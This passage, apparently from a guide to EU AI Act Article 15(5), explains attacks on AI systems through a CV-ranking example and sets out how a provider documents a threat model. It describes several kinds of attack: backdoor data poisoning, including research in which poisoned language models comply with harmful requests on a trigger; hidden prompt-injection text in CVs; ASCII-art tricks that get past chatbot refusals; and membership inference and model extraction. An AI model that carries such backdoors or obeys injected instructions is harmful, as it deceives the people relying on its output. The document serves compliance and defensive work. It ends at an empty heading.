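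The Act describes each attack in a few words at most. The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines several of the terms for use with Article 15(5), although the definitions may still change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) explains the mechanisms more fully, but this taxonomy, published by the US standards institute NIST, has no legal force in the EU.

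### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes training examples before the provider finishes the model. The training algorithm cannot distinguish these examples from legitimate ones.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks by their goal. Availability poisoning lowers accuracy on all inputs until the model is useless, so ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Targeted and backdoor poisoning damage integrity, and ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss them.

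In the recruitment example, an outsider can write an application but cannot choose the mark that recruiters give it, a restriction that researchers call "clean-label". Suppose a CV-writing agency puts the same unusual phrase into the CVs of 300 strong clients, and all 300 are among the company's 100,000 applications. The recruiters rightly mark them as qualified, and the model learns to associate the phrase with a good mark. The agency can then sell the phrase to weak applicants.

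The held-out test set would not expose this backdoor, even though it contains the trigger. A random split puts about 30 of the 300 applications into the test set, but those applicants are qualified, so the tool gets them right.

Systems that keep learning from outside data are easier to poison. Vassilev and colleagues mention attackers who sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In another case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, which caused the service to misclassify that family. The recruitment company would run a similar risk if it retrained the tool automatically on each month's applications.

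Earlier researchers assumed that someone attacking a language model controls a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that would mean planting 260 million. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

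They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish, so a successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

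Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally, and they scored about as well as clean models on standard benchmarks. A provider could therefore declare a correct accuracy figure for a model with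 a backdoor.

The recruitment company should not treat 250 as a safety threshold. The number comes from one simple behaviour in models trained from scratch, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Their results do weaken the argument that planted applications pose little risk because they could never be more than a tiny share of the company's 90,000 training examples.

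### Model poisoning

The Act defines model poisoning as an attack in which someone changes a pre-trained component before the provider builds on it. This can damage the integrity or availability of the finished system. For example, the recruitment company might download a language model from a public repository without noticing that it is an altered copy uploaded under a similar name.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a supply-chain attack that manipulates only the randomness used in training. It can lower the trained model's precision or recall on classes the attacker chooses, without the attacker changing the training data or setting the parameters directly.

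Their definition of model poisoning is broader than the Act's because it covers any direct change to a trained model. Much of the research concerns federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a central server combines the results. If the recruitment company let each employer train a copy on its own applications, a dishonest employer could send back changes that contain a backdoor. It is doubtful whether such changes count as "pre-trained components", but they would be just as harmful.

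The same attack can also be data poisoning for one company and model poisoning for another. If someone plants documents on the public web and a supplier trains a language model on them, the supplier suffers data poisoning. For the recruitment company, which buys the finished model as a pre-trained component, the attack is model poisoning. The recruitment company probably cannot inspect the supplier's data, so it has to rely on the supplier's information and its own tests of the model.

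The evidence is mixed on whether the company's own training would remove a backdoor from a model it had bought. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate, here the share of outputs after the trigger in which the model switched language, reached almost 100%. It fell only slowly when they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but three variants were too few to explain why. Vassilev and colleagues cite other work in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and safety training, so the company cannot assume that training on 90,000 clean applications would remove one.

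### Adversarial examples and model evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to the finished system without changing the model. The attack damages integrity because the system gives a wrong answer that it would not have given to the original input.

As in the formula for worst-case error, *A*(*x*) is the set of versions of an input *x* that the attacker could submit, and *y* is the correct answer. The loss *ℓ*(*x′*, *y*) is large when the model gives the correct answer a low score. The attacker looks for the version with the largest loss:

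*x\** = arg max *ℓ*(*x′*, *y*), over every *x′* in *A*(*x*)

Attackers use this graded loss because a count of right and wrong answers does not show whether a change has brought the model closer to an error. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate which direction of change in each part of the input raises the loss. The attacker changes every part slightly in its direction at the same time, moves the input back into the permitted set if it has left, and repeats the process.

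For images, *A*(*x*) usually contains every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a limit *ε*:

|*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*

Changes too small for a person to see can mislead a model because their effects add up. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose changing one value by 1/255 in the right direction moves the model's score towards a wrong answer by 0.001 on average. Changing a single value by 8/255 then moves the score by 0.008, but changing all 3,072 values by that much moves it by about 24.6, as long as the effects stay roughly proportional.

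An attacker who does not know the model's parameters can send the system many inputs and learn from its answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also prepare the input on a different model, since an input that misleads one model often misleads another. The second method is more realistic for a job applicant, who does not normally see the recruitment tool's score.

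### Permitted changes to texts and physical objects

A limit on pixel changes works for photographs because a tiny change in brightness never turns a cat into a dog, so the correct answer *y* stays the same throughout the permitted set. A limit on the number of changed characters does not work for text. It would permit changing "has a nursing licence" to "has no nursing licence", which alters two letters and reverses the correct answer. It would also forbid an applicant from rewriting a whole CV, even if every qualification stayed the same.

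Unlike shades of grey, words also have no intermediate values. Some changes are invisible to people but large for the model. A recruiter can't see white text on a white page, but the software that extracts the text may pass all of it to the model. The reverse can also happen. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on chatbots that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. People and models can still recognise the word, but the chatbot no longer refuses the request.

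An attacker who alters a physical object usually makes a large change to a small area. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. The frames and stickers are plainly visible, so a limit of 8/255 per pixel would exclude both attacks. It would also permit faint patterns that would disappear once the camera moved or the light changed. A threat model for physical attacks should instead consider what a person can wear, print or attach, and whether it still works from different distances and angles.

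Attackers outside the laboratory may not solve the optimisation problem. Vassilev and colleagues summarise a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing website detector had marked as uncertain. Apruzzese's team identified 100 adversarial examples, and the attackers had mostly used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A test that permitted only tiny pixel changes would have included none of these examples.

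The recruitment company could define *A*(*x*) as every version of an application that an experienced recruiter would mark the same way as the original. That set includes rewording and hidden text. It excludes an invented degree, which would also deceive a recruiter and is better treated as fraud than as evasion. No program can list the whole set, so recruiters would have to check at least a sample of the changed CVs.

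The draft CEN-CENELEC standard could lead providers to test only small changes to inputs, which would leave part of this item untested. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", but its definition of model evasion sets no limit on size. The Act's wording, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", sets no such limit either.

### Confidentiality attacks

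A confidentiality attack usually happens after deployment and may leave every answer correct. The attacker sends queries and uses the replies to infer information about the training data or the model. The draft standard gives membership inference, model inversion and model extraction as examples.

Membership inference reveals whether a record was in the training data. It works because models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on. In a simple version, the attacker calculates the model's loss on a record and infers that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. For the recruitment tool, a positive result would show that a person had applied for another job, information that their current employer might want.

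Many such guesses are wrong. Suppose 80% of the training applications fall below the threshold, as do 60% of similar applications that the company never used. If the attacker checks 1,000 people, of whom 100 are in the training data, the method picks out 80 of those 100 and 540 of the other 900, so only 13% of the people it picks out were in the training data. This average can hide a more serious leak, because a model may have memorised a few unusual applications so well that the attacker can be almost certain they were in the training data.

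Model inversion reconstructs what a typical member of a class looks like. The attacker repeatedly changes an input to raise the model's score for that class. The result resembles the training data but does not directly reproduce any record. With the recruitment tool, the attacker might produce something like its ideal CV for a warehouse job, which would help applicants manipulate the ranking and could expose a bias.

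Language models can also leak exact text. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can extract information such as email addresses from certain models at rates above 8%, although the model may attribute an address to the wrong person. They treat training data extraction as a separate attack from model inversion. Extraction is probably the greater danger for a tool trained on real CVs.

Model extraction produces a copy of the model or reveals facts about its design. A simple model is easy to copy. If the tool's score were a weighted sum of 50 features plus a constant, an attacker who could see exact scores would need only 51 suitable CVs, because each would give one equation for the 51 unknown numbers. Neural networks are much harder to copy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, exact extraction is impossible, and even finding a model that always gives the same answers can take a prohibitive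 amount of computation. Attackers can still build an approximate copy and use it to prepare evasion attacks. Researchers have also recovered one layer of commercial language models through ordinary queries.

The draft's definition of a confidentiality attack also covers system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model. In the recruitment tool, these might explain how to weigh experience against education. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a small, fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

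Paragraph 5 lists confidentiality attacks, but its first sentence concerns attempts to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", and someone who copies a model alters none of these. Recital 76, which the draft follows in its definition of cybersecurity, resolves most of this inconsistency because it also covers attempts to compromise a system's security properties.

A single defence will not cover every attack under this item. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the published result, protects against membership inference and the reconstruction of records. It offers no guarantee against model extraction because it protects the data, not the model.

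### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. The recruitment tool might combine the company's instructions, the vacancy and an applicant's CV. The model cannot reliably tell who wrote which sentence, so a sentence in the CV that looks like an instruction may change what the model does. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs commands entered as data.

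CEN-CENELEC defines two forms of prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker gives the instructions to the system while interacting with it. In the indirect form, the attacker puts them into data that the system processes later, such as a document or a web page. A hidden instruction in a CV is indirect, because the recruiter is the user and the CV is a document the tool reads. If the company added a chat window for applicants, an applicant who typed the same instruction there would be using the direct form.

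The Act mentions neither form. Evasion is the closest item on its list, since a CV with a hidden instruction is an input designed to make the model err. The tool's purpose is to rank applicants by suitability, so a ranking based on an applicant's hidden instruction is a mistake, even though developers trained the model to follow instructions. Prompt injection fits the draft's definition of model evasion better than its definition of an adversarial example, because an injected instruction can be a whole paragraph, which is hardly a small perturbation.

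Evasion does not cover every use of prompt injection. A hidden instruction that makes the tool reveal another applicant's address is a confidentiality attack, and one that starts a very long task is an availability attack. If the tool stores CVs and retrieves them later for comparison, a planted instruction could also fall under the draft's definition of data poisoning, which includes data used during retrieval, whereas the Act's covers only training data.

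The most sensible solution is to treat prompt injection as a technique and classify each case by its effect. A provider can then list prompt injection separately in its documentation and note which of the Act's items each case concerns. The draft standard suits this approach because it covers threats to generative models in a separate clause, after the clauses on the Act's five items.

The provider cannot leave out prompt injection, however it is classified. Nolte and colleagues read the Act's list as non-exhaustive, and an applicant's hidden instructions fall under the general rule in the first sentence of paragraph 5 in any case. It is less clear whether that rule covers a recruiter who types instructions to extract the system prompt, because it concerns "unauthorised third parties" and the recruiter's employer has a licence to use the tool. This remains unclear even if the contract forbids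 what the recruiter is doing.

### Model flaws and AI-specific vulnerabilities

The last item on the list, "model flaws", is the vaguest. Nolte and colleagues point out that the term has no established counterpart in machine-learning research. In software, a flaw usually means a bug caused by a programmer's mistake, but the attacks listed before "model flaws" in the Act can succeed against a model that works exactly as its developers intended.

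The term "model flaws" has at least three possible readings. It could mean only coding errors, which would leave out most of the weaknesses peculiar to AI systems. It could mean any deficiency, including ordinary inaccuracy, but then a paragraph about attackers would duplicate the rules on accuracy and robustness. Nolte and colleagues prefer a reading between these two, in which the term covers flaws that let someone exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities.

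The draft standard partly supports that reading. Its introduction lists "exploitation of model flaws" among the threats to AI systems, and one of its testing clauses concerns "model or algorithm exploitation". The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also excludes design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, but it does not interpret the Act.

Suppose the recruitment tool has learned to prefer long CVs. If honest applicants with long CVs receive slightly better ranks, the preference is a problem of accuracy and perhaps of fairness. Once applicants discover it and pad their CVs, it becomes a model flaw in the sense that Nolte and colleagues propose. The padding is evasion, so the category of model flaws overlaps with the others. Naming it separately is still useful because it draws attention to weaknesses that the provider can repair before anyone exploits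 them.

Their reading depends on what makes a vulnerability AI-specific, which the Act does not define either. Nolte and colleagues suggest a hypothetical test in which one replaces the AI model with a non-AI model, such as a set of rules written by experts. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. For the recruitment tool, the test gives these results:

| Weakness | After replacing the model with rules | AI-specific? |
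|---|---|---|
| Someone can plant applications in the training data | Disappears, because the rules need no training data | Yes |
| The tool follows instructions hidden in a CV | Disappears | Yes |
| An employer's account has a weak password | Remains | No |
| Hidden keywords in a CV raise its rank | Remains if the rules count keywords | Depends on the rules |
| A competitor can copy the scoring method through queries | Remains if the rules add up points | Depends on the rules |

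The test works well for the first three weaknesses, but for the last two the answer depends on which replacement rules one imagines. A points system is easier to copy than a neural network, so a provider applying the test could classify model extraction as a conventional vulnerability, even though the Act lists confidentiality attacks among the AI-specific ones. A provider who uses the test should state which replacement it assumed and treat any attack named in the Act's list as AI-specific, whatever the result.

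The classification matters because the Act's more detailed duty to take measures against attacks and the draft standard both apply to AI-specific vulnerabilities, so neither covers the weak password. The password is still a system vulnerability under the first sentence of paragraph 5, and the draft refers providers to conventional cybersecurity standards for such problems.

### The NIST and MITRE taxonomies

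The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks mainly by the property they damage and the access they require. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue from a US non-profit research organisation, organises them by the attacker's steps instead. Version 2026.07 has 16 "tactics", which are intermediate aims such as gaining access to a model or stealing information. Each tactic can involve several techniques, and one attack normally involves several tactics. The last column of the table below lists tactics whose descriptions fit each attack, although MITRE itself does not map them to the Act.

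| Article 15(5) | NIST taxonomy, with identifiers | Closest ATLAS tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024) | AI Attack Staging, Persistence |
| Model poisoning | Model poisoning (.011, .026, .051) | AI Attack Staging, Persistence |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Evasion (.022), black-box evasion (.025) | AI Attack Staging, Impact |
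| Confidentiality attacks | Model extraction (.031), reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), prompt extraction (.035), data extraction (.038) | Exfiltration |
| Model flaws | No equivalent | No single tactic |
| Not named: prompt injection | Prompt injection (.018), indirect prompt injection (.015) | Depends on the attacker's aim |
| Not named: overloading the model | Energy-latency attacks (.014) | Impact |

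The final row covers energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a model consume as much time or electricity as possible. A few specially written CVs might delay the recruitment tool's rankings until after an employer's deadline, even if every ranking was correct. The Act's list does not include attacks on availability as such, but a severe delay would probably count as altering the system's performance under the first sentence of paragraph 5.

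Similar names can mislead a provider who moves between these documents. The ATLAS tactic "Defense Evasion" means avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as a malware detector. It would not cover a CV that misleads a ranking tool, which would count as model evasion under the Act. Since June 2025, NIST's publication record for Vassilev and colleagues has listed an error on the page where the index of identifiers begins, so it is safer to cite a NIST attack by name as well as by identifier.

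ATLAS is most useful for describing a whole attack. An applicant might read the recruitment company's website to find out which language model it uses (Reconnaissance), obtain a similar model (Resource Development), use it to prepare a CV (AI Attack Staging) and submit the CV through an employer's web form (Initial Access). The Act's list covers only the moment when the CV misleads the tool. The company could also make the earlier steps harder, for instance by not publishing the name of its model.

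ATLAS also grades each technique by the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that "feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. A provider could use these grades to decide which attacks to examine first, but they reflect how well a technique's use is documented more than how dangerous it is. Version 2026.07 rates collecting public AI models, data and software as realized but reading companies' technical blogs as only feasible, although reading a blog is easier.

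Providers may soon have code for simulating prompt injection, in addition to a catalogue of attacks. MITRE (2026) has developed code that imitates attacks on AI systems and plans to release it publicly. The first scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

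## What a documented threat model contains

A threat model is a written statement of what the provider is protecting, who might attack it, what goals, knowledge, access and resources those attackers have, and what assumptions the provider makes. Article 15(5) names classes of attack, which are too broad to test against without these details. For example, a provider can test the claim "The recruitment tool resists prompt injection" only after writing down who injects the instructions, how often they can try and what counts as success. The textbook chapter *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* describes a threat model as a structured way to identify, evaluate and prioritise security risks, starting with the attack surface, meaning the points at which an attacker could reach the system.

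### System boundary and assets

The system boundary marks which components the claim covers. For the recruitment tool, these are the software that extracts text from CVs, the language model and its standing instructions, the stored applications, and the page where recruiters see the ranking. The employer's email system is outside the boundary. Assets are things inside the boundary that an attacker could damage or steal, such as the training data, the model's parameters, applicants' personal details and the ranking.

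If the threat model does not state the system's boundary, testers may examine only the language model. They would paste plain text into it and never discover that the extraction software passes on hidden white text. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), stresses that Article 15 applies to the whole system. If the threat model does not list the assets, the company may look only for wrong answers and overlook theft.

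The boundary should also include functions the product does not use. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from one of the EU's recognised standards bodies, gives the example of a model that can read images but is used in a product that needs only text. If the recruitment tool sent whole pages to such a model, an applicant could put instructions for it in their CV photograph.

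### Attackers, goals and knowledge

An applicant wants a better rank, a competitor wants a copy of the model, and an applicant's current employer may want to know who is looking for another job. If the threat model does not record these goals, testers tend to measure whether an attack lowers overall accuracy. But an applicant only wants to raise the rank of one CV, and accuracy on 2,000 applications can stay at 92% when that happens.

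The list of attackers should include staff and legitimate users as well as outsiders. In its eleventh guide, on cybersecurity, AESIA (2025) counts among the "unauthorised third parties" of Article 15(5) both staff who act outside their role and legitimate users who misuse a system, for example to extract other users' queries. The Act leaves unclear the status of the recruiter who tries to extract the tool's system prompt, but on AESIA's reading the recruiter is an attacker. That reading does not bind a court, but a provider that adopts it is less likely to leave out an important attacker.

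Security engineers distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge ("white-box" access) has the model's design and parameters and perhaps its training data. One with partial knowledge ("grey-box" access) might know which language model the company bought. One with only query access ("black-box") can submit inputs and see the outputs. Most applicants have even less access, because they never see their score. If a report omits the level, "no attack succeeded" could mean that the tool is strong or that the testers knew nothing about it.

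### Access, permitted changes and budget

Access covers the points where an attacker can reach the system. An applicant can upload a CV but can't edit the vacancy or see the ranking. That would change if the company offered employers free trial accounts, because an applicant could open one, invent a vacancy and test versions of a CV until one scored well. If the threat model left out access, the sales department would have no reason to tell the security team about the trial accounts.

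The permitted changes are those an attacker may make to the inputs or the training data. For CVs, the company can use the set *A*(*x*) defined earlier, which contains every version that an experienced recruiter would mark the same way as the original. For data poisoning, it might permit 300 planted applications. If it leaves the changes undefined, one tester may try only spelling mistakes while another invents degrees, and their results will not be comparable.

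A budget limits the attacker's queries, time and money. Suppose a competitor needs the tool's answers on 50,000 applications to train a copy. If the company charges €0.10 per application, the answers would cost €5,000. Paying recruiters €30 an hour to mark the same applications, at two minutes each, would cost €50,000, so the competitor has a financial reason to copy the tool. If the company limited each account to 1,000 applications a day, collecting the answers would take 50 days with one account or five days with ten.

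The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers to protect any interface through which outside customers' programs use a model, and includes limits of this kind among its examples. But the company cannot tell whether a limit of 1,000 applications a day is useful unless it specifies the attacker's budget.

### Attack classes included and excluded

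The company should go through every item in Article 15(5), add the attacks it knows that the article does not name, and record for each whether the threat model includes it. An exclusion needs a reason that someone else can check. For example:

- The company excludes poisoning through federated learning because employers do not train copies of the model.
- It excludes side-channel attacks that measure power use, because outsiders cannot get near its hardware. It does not exclude those that measure response times, which anyone with an account can observe.
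- It excludes invented degrees as fraud, which employers check by other means.
- It leaves weak passwords to its conventional security documentation.

A documented threat model lists the classes of attack it excludes and gives a reason for each. Otherwise, an authority cannot tell whether the company judged an attack irrelevant or forgot it. A lack of customer reports is a poor reason to exclude an attack, since an applicant whose attack succeeds has no motive to report it.

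### Success criterion, assumptions and tests

A success criterion defines which results count as a successful attack. For hidden instructions, it could be that a CV that scored below the threshold of 50 scores 50 or more once the instructions are added. The starting score matters because, in the earlier test, the tool placed 140 of 1,800 unqualified applicants above the threshold without any attack. If the criterion were only "an unqualified applicant scores at least 50", the success rate would be 7.8% even with no hidden instructions.

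The criterion also has to state what the attack success rate is a percentage of. Suppose testers take 200 low-scoring CVs and make 20 versions of each, with differently worded hidden instructions. If 80 of the 4,000 versions succeed, and those 80 come from 40 different CVs, the attack succeeds on 2% of versions but 20% of CVs. A company that has not chosen between the two measures in advance will be tempted to publish the lower figure.

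Assumptions are conditions that the claim depends on but the tests do not check. The company might assume that applicants cannot see scores, that its supplier keeps the language model secure and that a recruiter reads every shortlisted CV. If the company does not write these assumptions down, it may not notice when one stops being true.

Every threat then needs a test, a measure and a limit. Under Article 9, the company must set the limit before testing, so that the result cannot influence it. The limit must also suit the size of the test. Four successful attacks among 200 CVs is a rate of 2%, but a true rate of about 4.5% could plausibly produce so few. The result therefore supports a limit of 5% but not 2%, and only for attacks like those in the test.

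Finally, the document needs an owner, a date, the version of the system it describes, and a list of events that trigger a review, such as a new language model or a new way for outsiders to submit files. Otherwise the threat model may become outdated without anyone being responsible for noticing. The owner should have the authority to delay a release.

### A worked example

The table applies these parts to six threats. The budgets and limits are examples of what a company might choose, and neither the Act nor a standard prescribes them.

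| Threat | Attacker and goal | Knowledge and access | Budget | The attack succeeds if | Test and limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a CV (evasion) | Applicant who wants an interview | Knows which language model the tool uses; uploads files; sees no scores | 20 versions | A score below 50 rises to 50 or more | 200 low-scoring CVs, 20 versions each; at most 4 CVs succeed |
| Poisoned language model from a third party (model poisoning) | Outsider who wants to sell applicants a trigger phrase | Full knowledge of the altered model; no access to the company | Several months | The phrase lifts a score below 50 to 50 or more | Check the file's origin; try suspicious phrases in 200 low-scoring CVs; investigate every success |
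| Planted applications (data poisoning) | CV-writing agency that wants to sell a phrase | Writes applications but not the recruiters' marks | 300 of 100,000 applications | As above | Train a trial version with 300 planted applications; at most 4 of 200 CVs succeed |
| Copying the model (confidentiality) | Competitor who wants to save on training data | Query access through a paid account; sees scores | 50,000 queries, €5,000 | A copy finds 80% of the applicants whom the tool shortlists, with an equally long list | Build a copy within the budget; it finds fewer than 80% |
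| Finding out who applied (confidentiality) | Employer who suspects that an employee is leaving | Paid account; has the employee's CV; sees scores | 1,000 queries | The attacker correctly identifies a CV as training data | With false alarms on 1% of unused CVs, the attack identifies at most 2% of training CVs |
| Slow CVs (availability) | Person who wants an employer to miss a deadline | Uploads files | 50 files | The ranking takes over an hour | Add 50 slow CVs to 500 ordinary ones; the ranking finishes within an hour |

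In the row on hidden instructions, the test counts CVs rather than versions. This is deliberately strict, because an applicant who sees no scores cannot tell which of the 20 versions works best. The strictness suits the possible harm, since ETSI's guide rates indirect prompt injection as high risk when a chatbot application helps with recruitment and low risk when it summarises internal documents.

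The poisoned model is the hardest of the six to test. ETSI's standard requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for the model components they make available to others. A matching hash shows that the company has the file its supplier released, but the hash will also match if someone poisoned the supplier's training data. ETSI also requires developers to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, but a tester can try only the trigger phrases that someone has thought of. The company therefore has to record that it assumes the supplier is honest and competent, and that an undiscovered trigger remains a risk.

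The criterion for copying requires the copy to find 80% of the applicants the tool shortlists. This is much harder than simply agreeing with the tool on most applicants, and a copy that does it is closer to something a competitor could sell. At a threshold of 50, the tool shortlists 320 of 2,000 applicants, so a worthless copy that rejects everyone would still agree with it on 84% of them.

### Whether the Act requires a threat model

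The Act never uses the term "threat model", but it arguably requires the content of one. Article 15(5) requires cybersecurity solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and a provider can hardly fit solutions to risks without working out who might attack and how. Article 9 requires the provider to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as part of a documented risk management system. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe that system in detail, along with the cybersecurity measures and the test reports.

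Hidden instructions in CVs are clearly foreseeable and could keep an honest applicant from getting an interview. A provider that analysed this risk, chose measures to address it and reported its tests would have written most of a threat model, even if it called the document something else. The European Commission's JRC report similarly concludes that compliance requires a security risk assessment that takes account of the system's design.

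On the opposing reading, Article 15(5) requires a resilient system and suitable measures but does not prescribe a particular analysis. It requires measures against the listed attacks only "where appropriate". Annex IV requires a description of the cybersecurity measures the provider put in place and does not mention attackers the provider considered and dismissed. Article 9 is also narrower than a threat model because it covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a competitor who copies the model mainly reduces the company's revenue. A list of measures and a general risk analysis would then be enough.

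This second reading is right that the Act prescribes no separate document and does not expressly require a provider to record an attacker's budget or the classes it excluded. But a provider can rely on "where appropriate" only if it can explain why a measure was inappropriate, and that explanation will have to refer to attackers and circumstances. The phrase also qualifies only the list of AI-specific measures, not the general rule that solutions must suit the risks.

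The Act is best read as requiring a documented analysis of attacks that could foreseeably harm people, while leaving the format and much of the detail to the provider. Even model copying probably belongs in that analysis to some extent, since an attacker can use a copy to prepare CVs that mislead the tool. No court has yet ruled on the question. The duty to assess risks is clearer for a provider that relies on the Cyber Resilience Act instead. Recital 77 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, refers to an assessment of the cybersecurity risks of products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act.

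### How the parts fit prEN 18282

The draft cybersecurity standard, which may still change, has a more definite structure than the Act. Its clauses cover the system's circumstances, then vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then measures, testing and documentation. A vulnerability is a weakness, such as the tool's tendency to follow instructions in a CV. A threat is something that could exploit that weakness, such as an applicant who hides instructions in a CV. A risk combines the probability of the damage with its size. The table matches the parts of a threat model to the closest headings in CEN-CENELEC's published contents list.

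| Part of the threat model | Closest headings in prEN 18282 |
|---|---|
| System boundary and assets | 6.2 Scope and operational context; 6.3 Cybersecurity-relevant assets; Annex D AI-specific assets |
| Attackers and goals | 8.2 Threat identification process |
| Knowledge | 11.5.4 Attacker knowledge assumptions |
| Access and permitted changes | 6.4 Operating and deployment circumstances; 11.5.3 Test design and execution |
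| Budget | No heading |
| Classes included | 8.3 Scope of AI-specific threats; 11.5.2 Identification of relevant adversarial attacks |
| Classes excluded | 9.2 Determination of cybersecurity risks relevance; 9.3 Risk acceptance and linkage to AI system risk control measures |
| Success criterion | 11.9 Acceptance criteria |
| Assumptions | 6 Determination of relevant circumstances for AI cybersecurity |
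| Tests and measures | 11.3 to 11.8, on types of testing; 12.6 Documentation of technical measures and testing |
| Owner, date and review triggers | 11.2 Life cycle triggers; no heading for the owner |

The clauses cover attacker knowledge under testing, not under threats. A provider that works through them in order might therefore make its assumptions about what attackers know only when it designs the tests, after ranking the risks. It would be better to make them earlier, because an attack that needs the model's parameters is much less likely than one that needs only a PDF editor.

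The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk is also broader than the risk Article 9 covers. CEN-CENELEC defines it as potential "loss or disruption" from an incident and mentions harm to an organisation in a note. A competitor copying the model therefore counts as a cybersecurity risk even if Article 9 does not cover the company's loss. The draft does not set up a separate risk management system, so the provider would add its findings to the one Article 9 requires. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure but has to justify it in the technical documentation. This justification is easier to write and check when the threat model already names the attacker the measure should stop.

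### What ETSI, AESIA and the JRC ask for

Among the published documents, ETSI's standard comes closest to a requirement for threat modelling. It requires developers and system operators, who roughly correspond to the Act's providers and deployers, to analyse threats and manage security risks. It recommends that their threat modelling cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, and include regular reviews. They must repeat the modelling for any security risks that arise when they add or update a setting. The standard also requires a comprehensive inventory of assets and their connections.

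If a developer cannot resolve a threat, it must tell the system operators about it, and they must tell the users. The recruitment company would have to warn employers that some hidden instructions may still get through, and employers could then ask recruiters to look at the original files.

ETSI's guide advises developers to record the likelihood and severity of each threat in the threat model and to take mitigations from public catalogues such as MITRE's. It also suggests that larger organisations require a completed threat model before approving deployment, while small ones can use standard templates. The guide is a technical report and contains no requirements.

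AESIA recommends "a rigorous threat model to understand all possible attack vectors", aligned with the provider's analysis of risks to people's rights, health and property. No provider can identify every possible attack, and AESIA warns that its own catalogue of threats is incomplete. A more practical suggestion is to list assets and the people who work with them, and to record who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each combination of person, asset and vulnerability.

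In one of AESIA's examples, a system identifies employees by camera to record their attendance. An attacker might wear a T-shirt with a pattern that makes the system record someone else. AESIA names the vulnerability, the defences and periodic penetration tests, but sets no maximum attack success rate, so a provider that copied the example would not know which test results counted as a failure.

The JRC report is more general and asks for a continuous process that combines established cybersecurity practice with AI-specific controls. Its most useful principle is that a system can comply even if its model remains vulnerable, as long as other measures reduce the risk. The recruitment tool, for example, could turn each CV into an image and read the text from that, so that white text doesn't reach the model. The report also warns that some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies may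 be unable to comply.

EN 304 223, the AESIA guide and the JRC report do not give a presumption of conformity with Article 15. National standards bodies had to adopt EN 304 223 as a European Standard by 30 September 2026, but adoption alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives and regulations. AESIA describes its guide as non-binding and plans to update it for the Digital Omnibus. The JRC report analyses the Commission's proposal for the Act, not the text the EU adopted in 2024. A provider can still cite all three as evidence of good practice.

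### Whether the attackers are realistic

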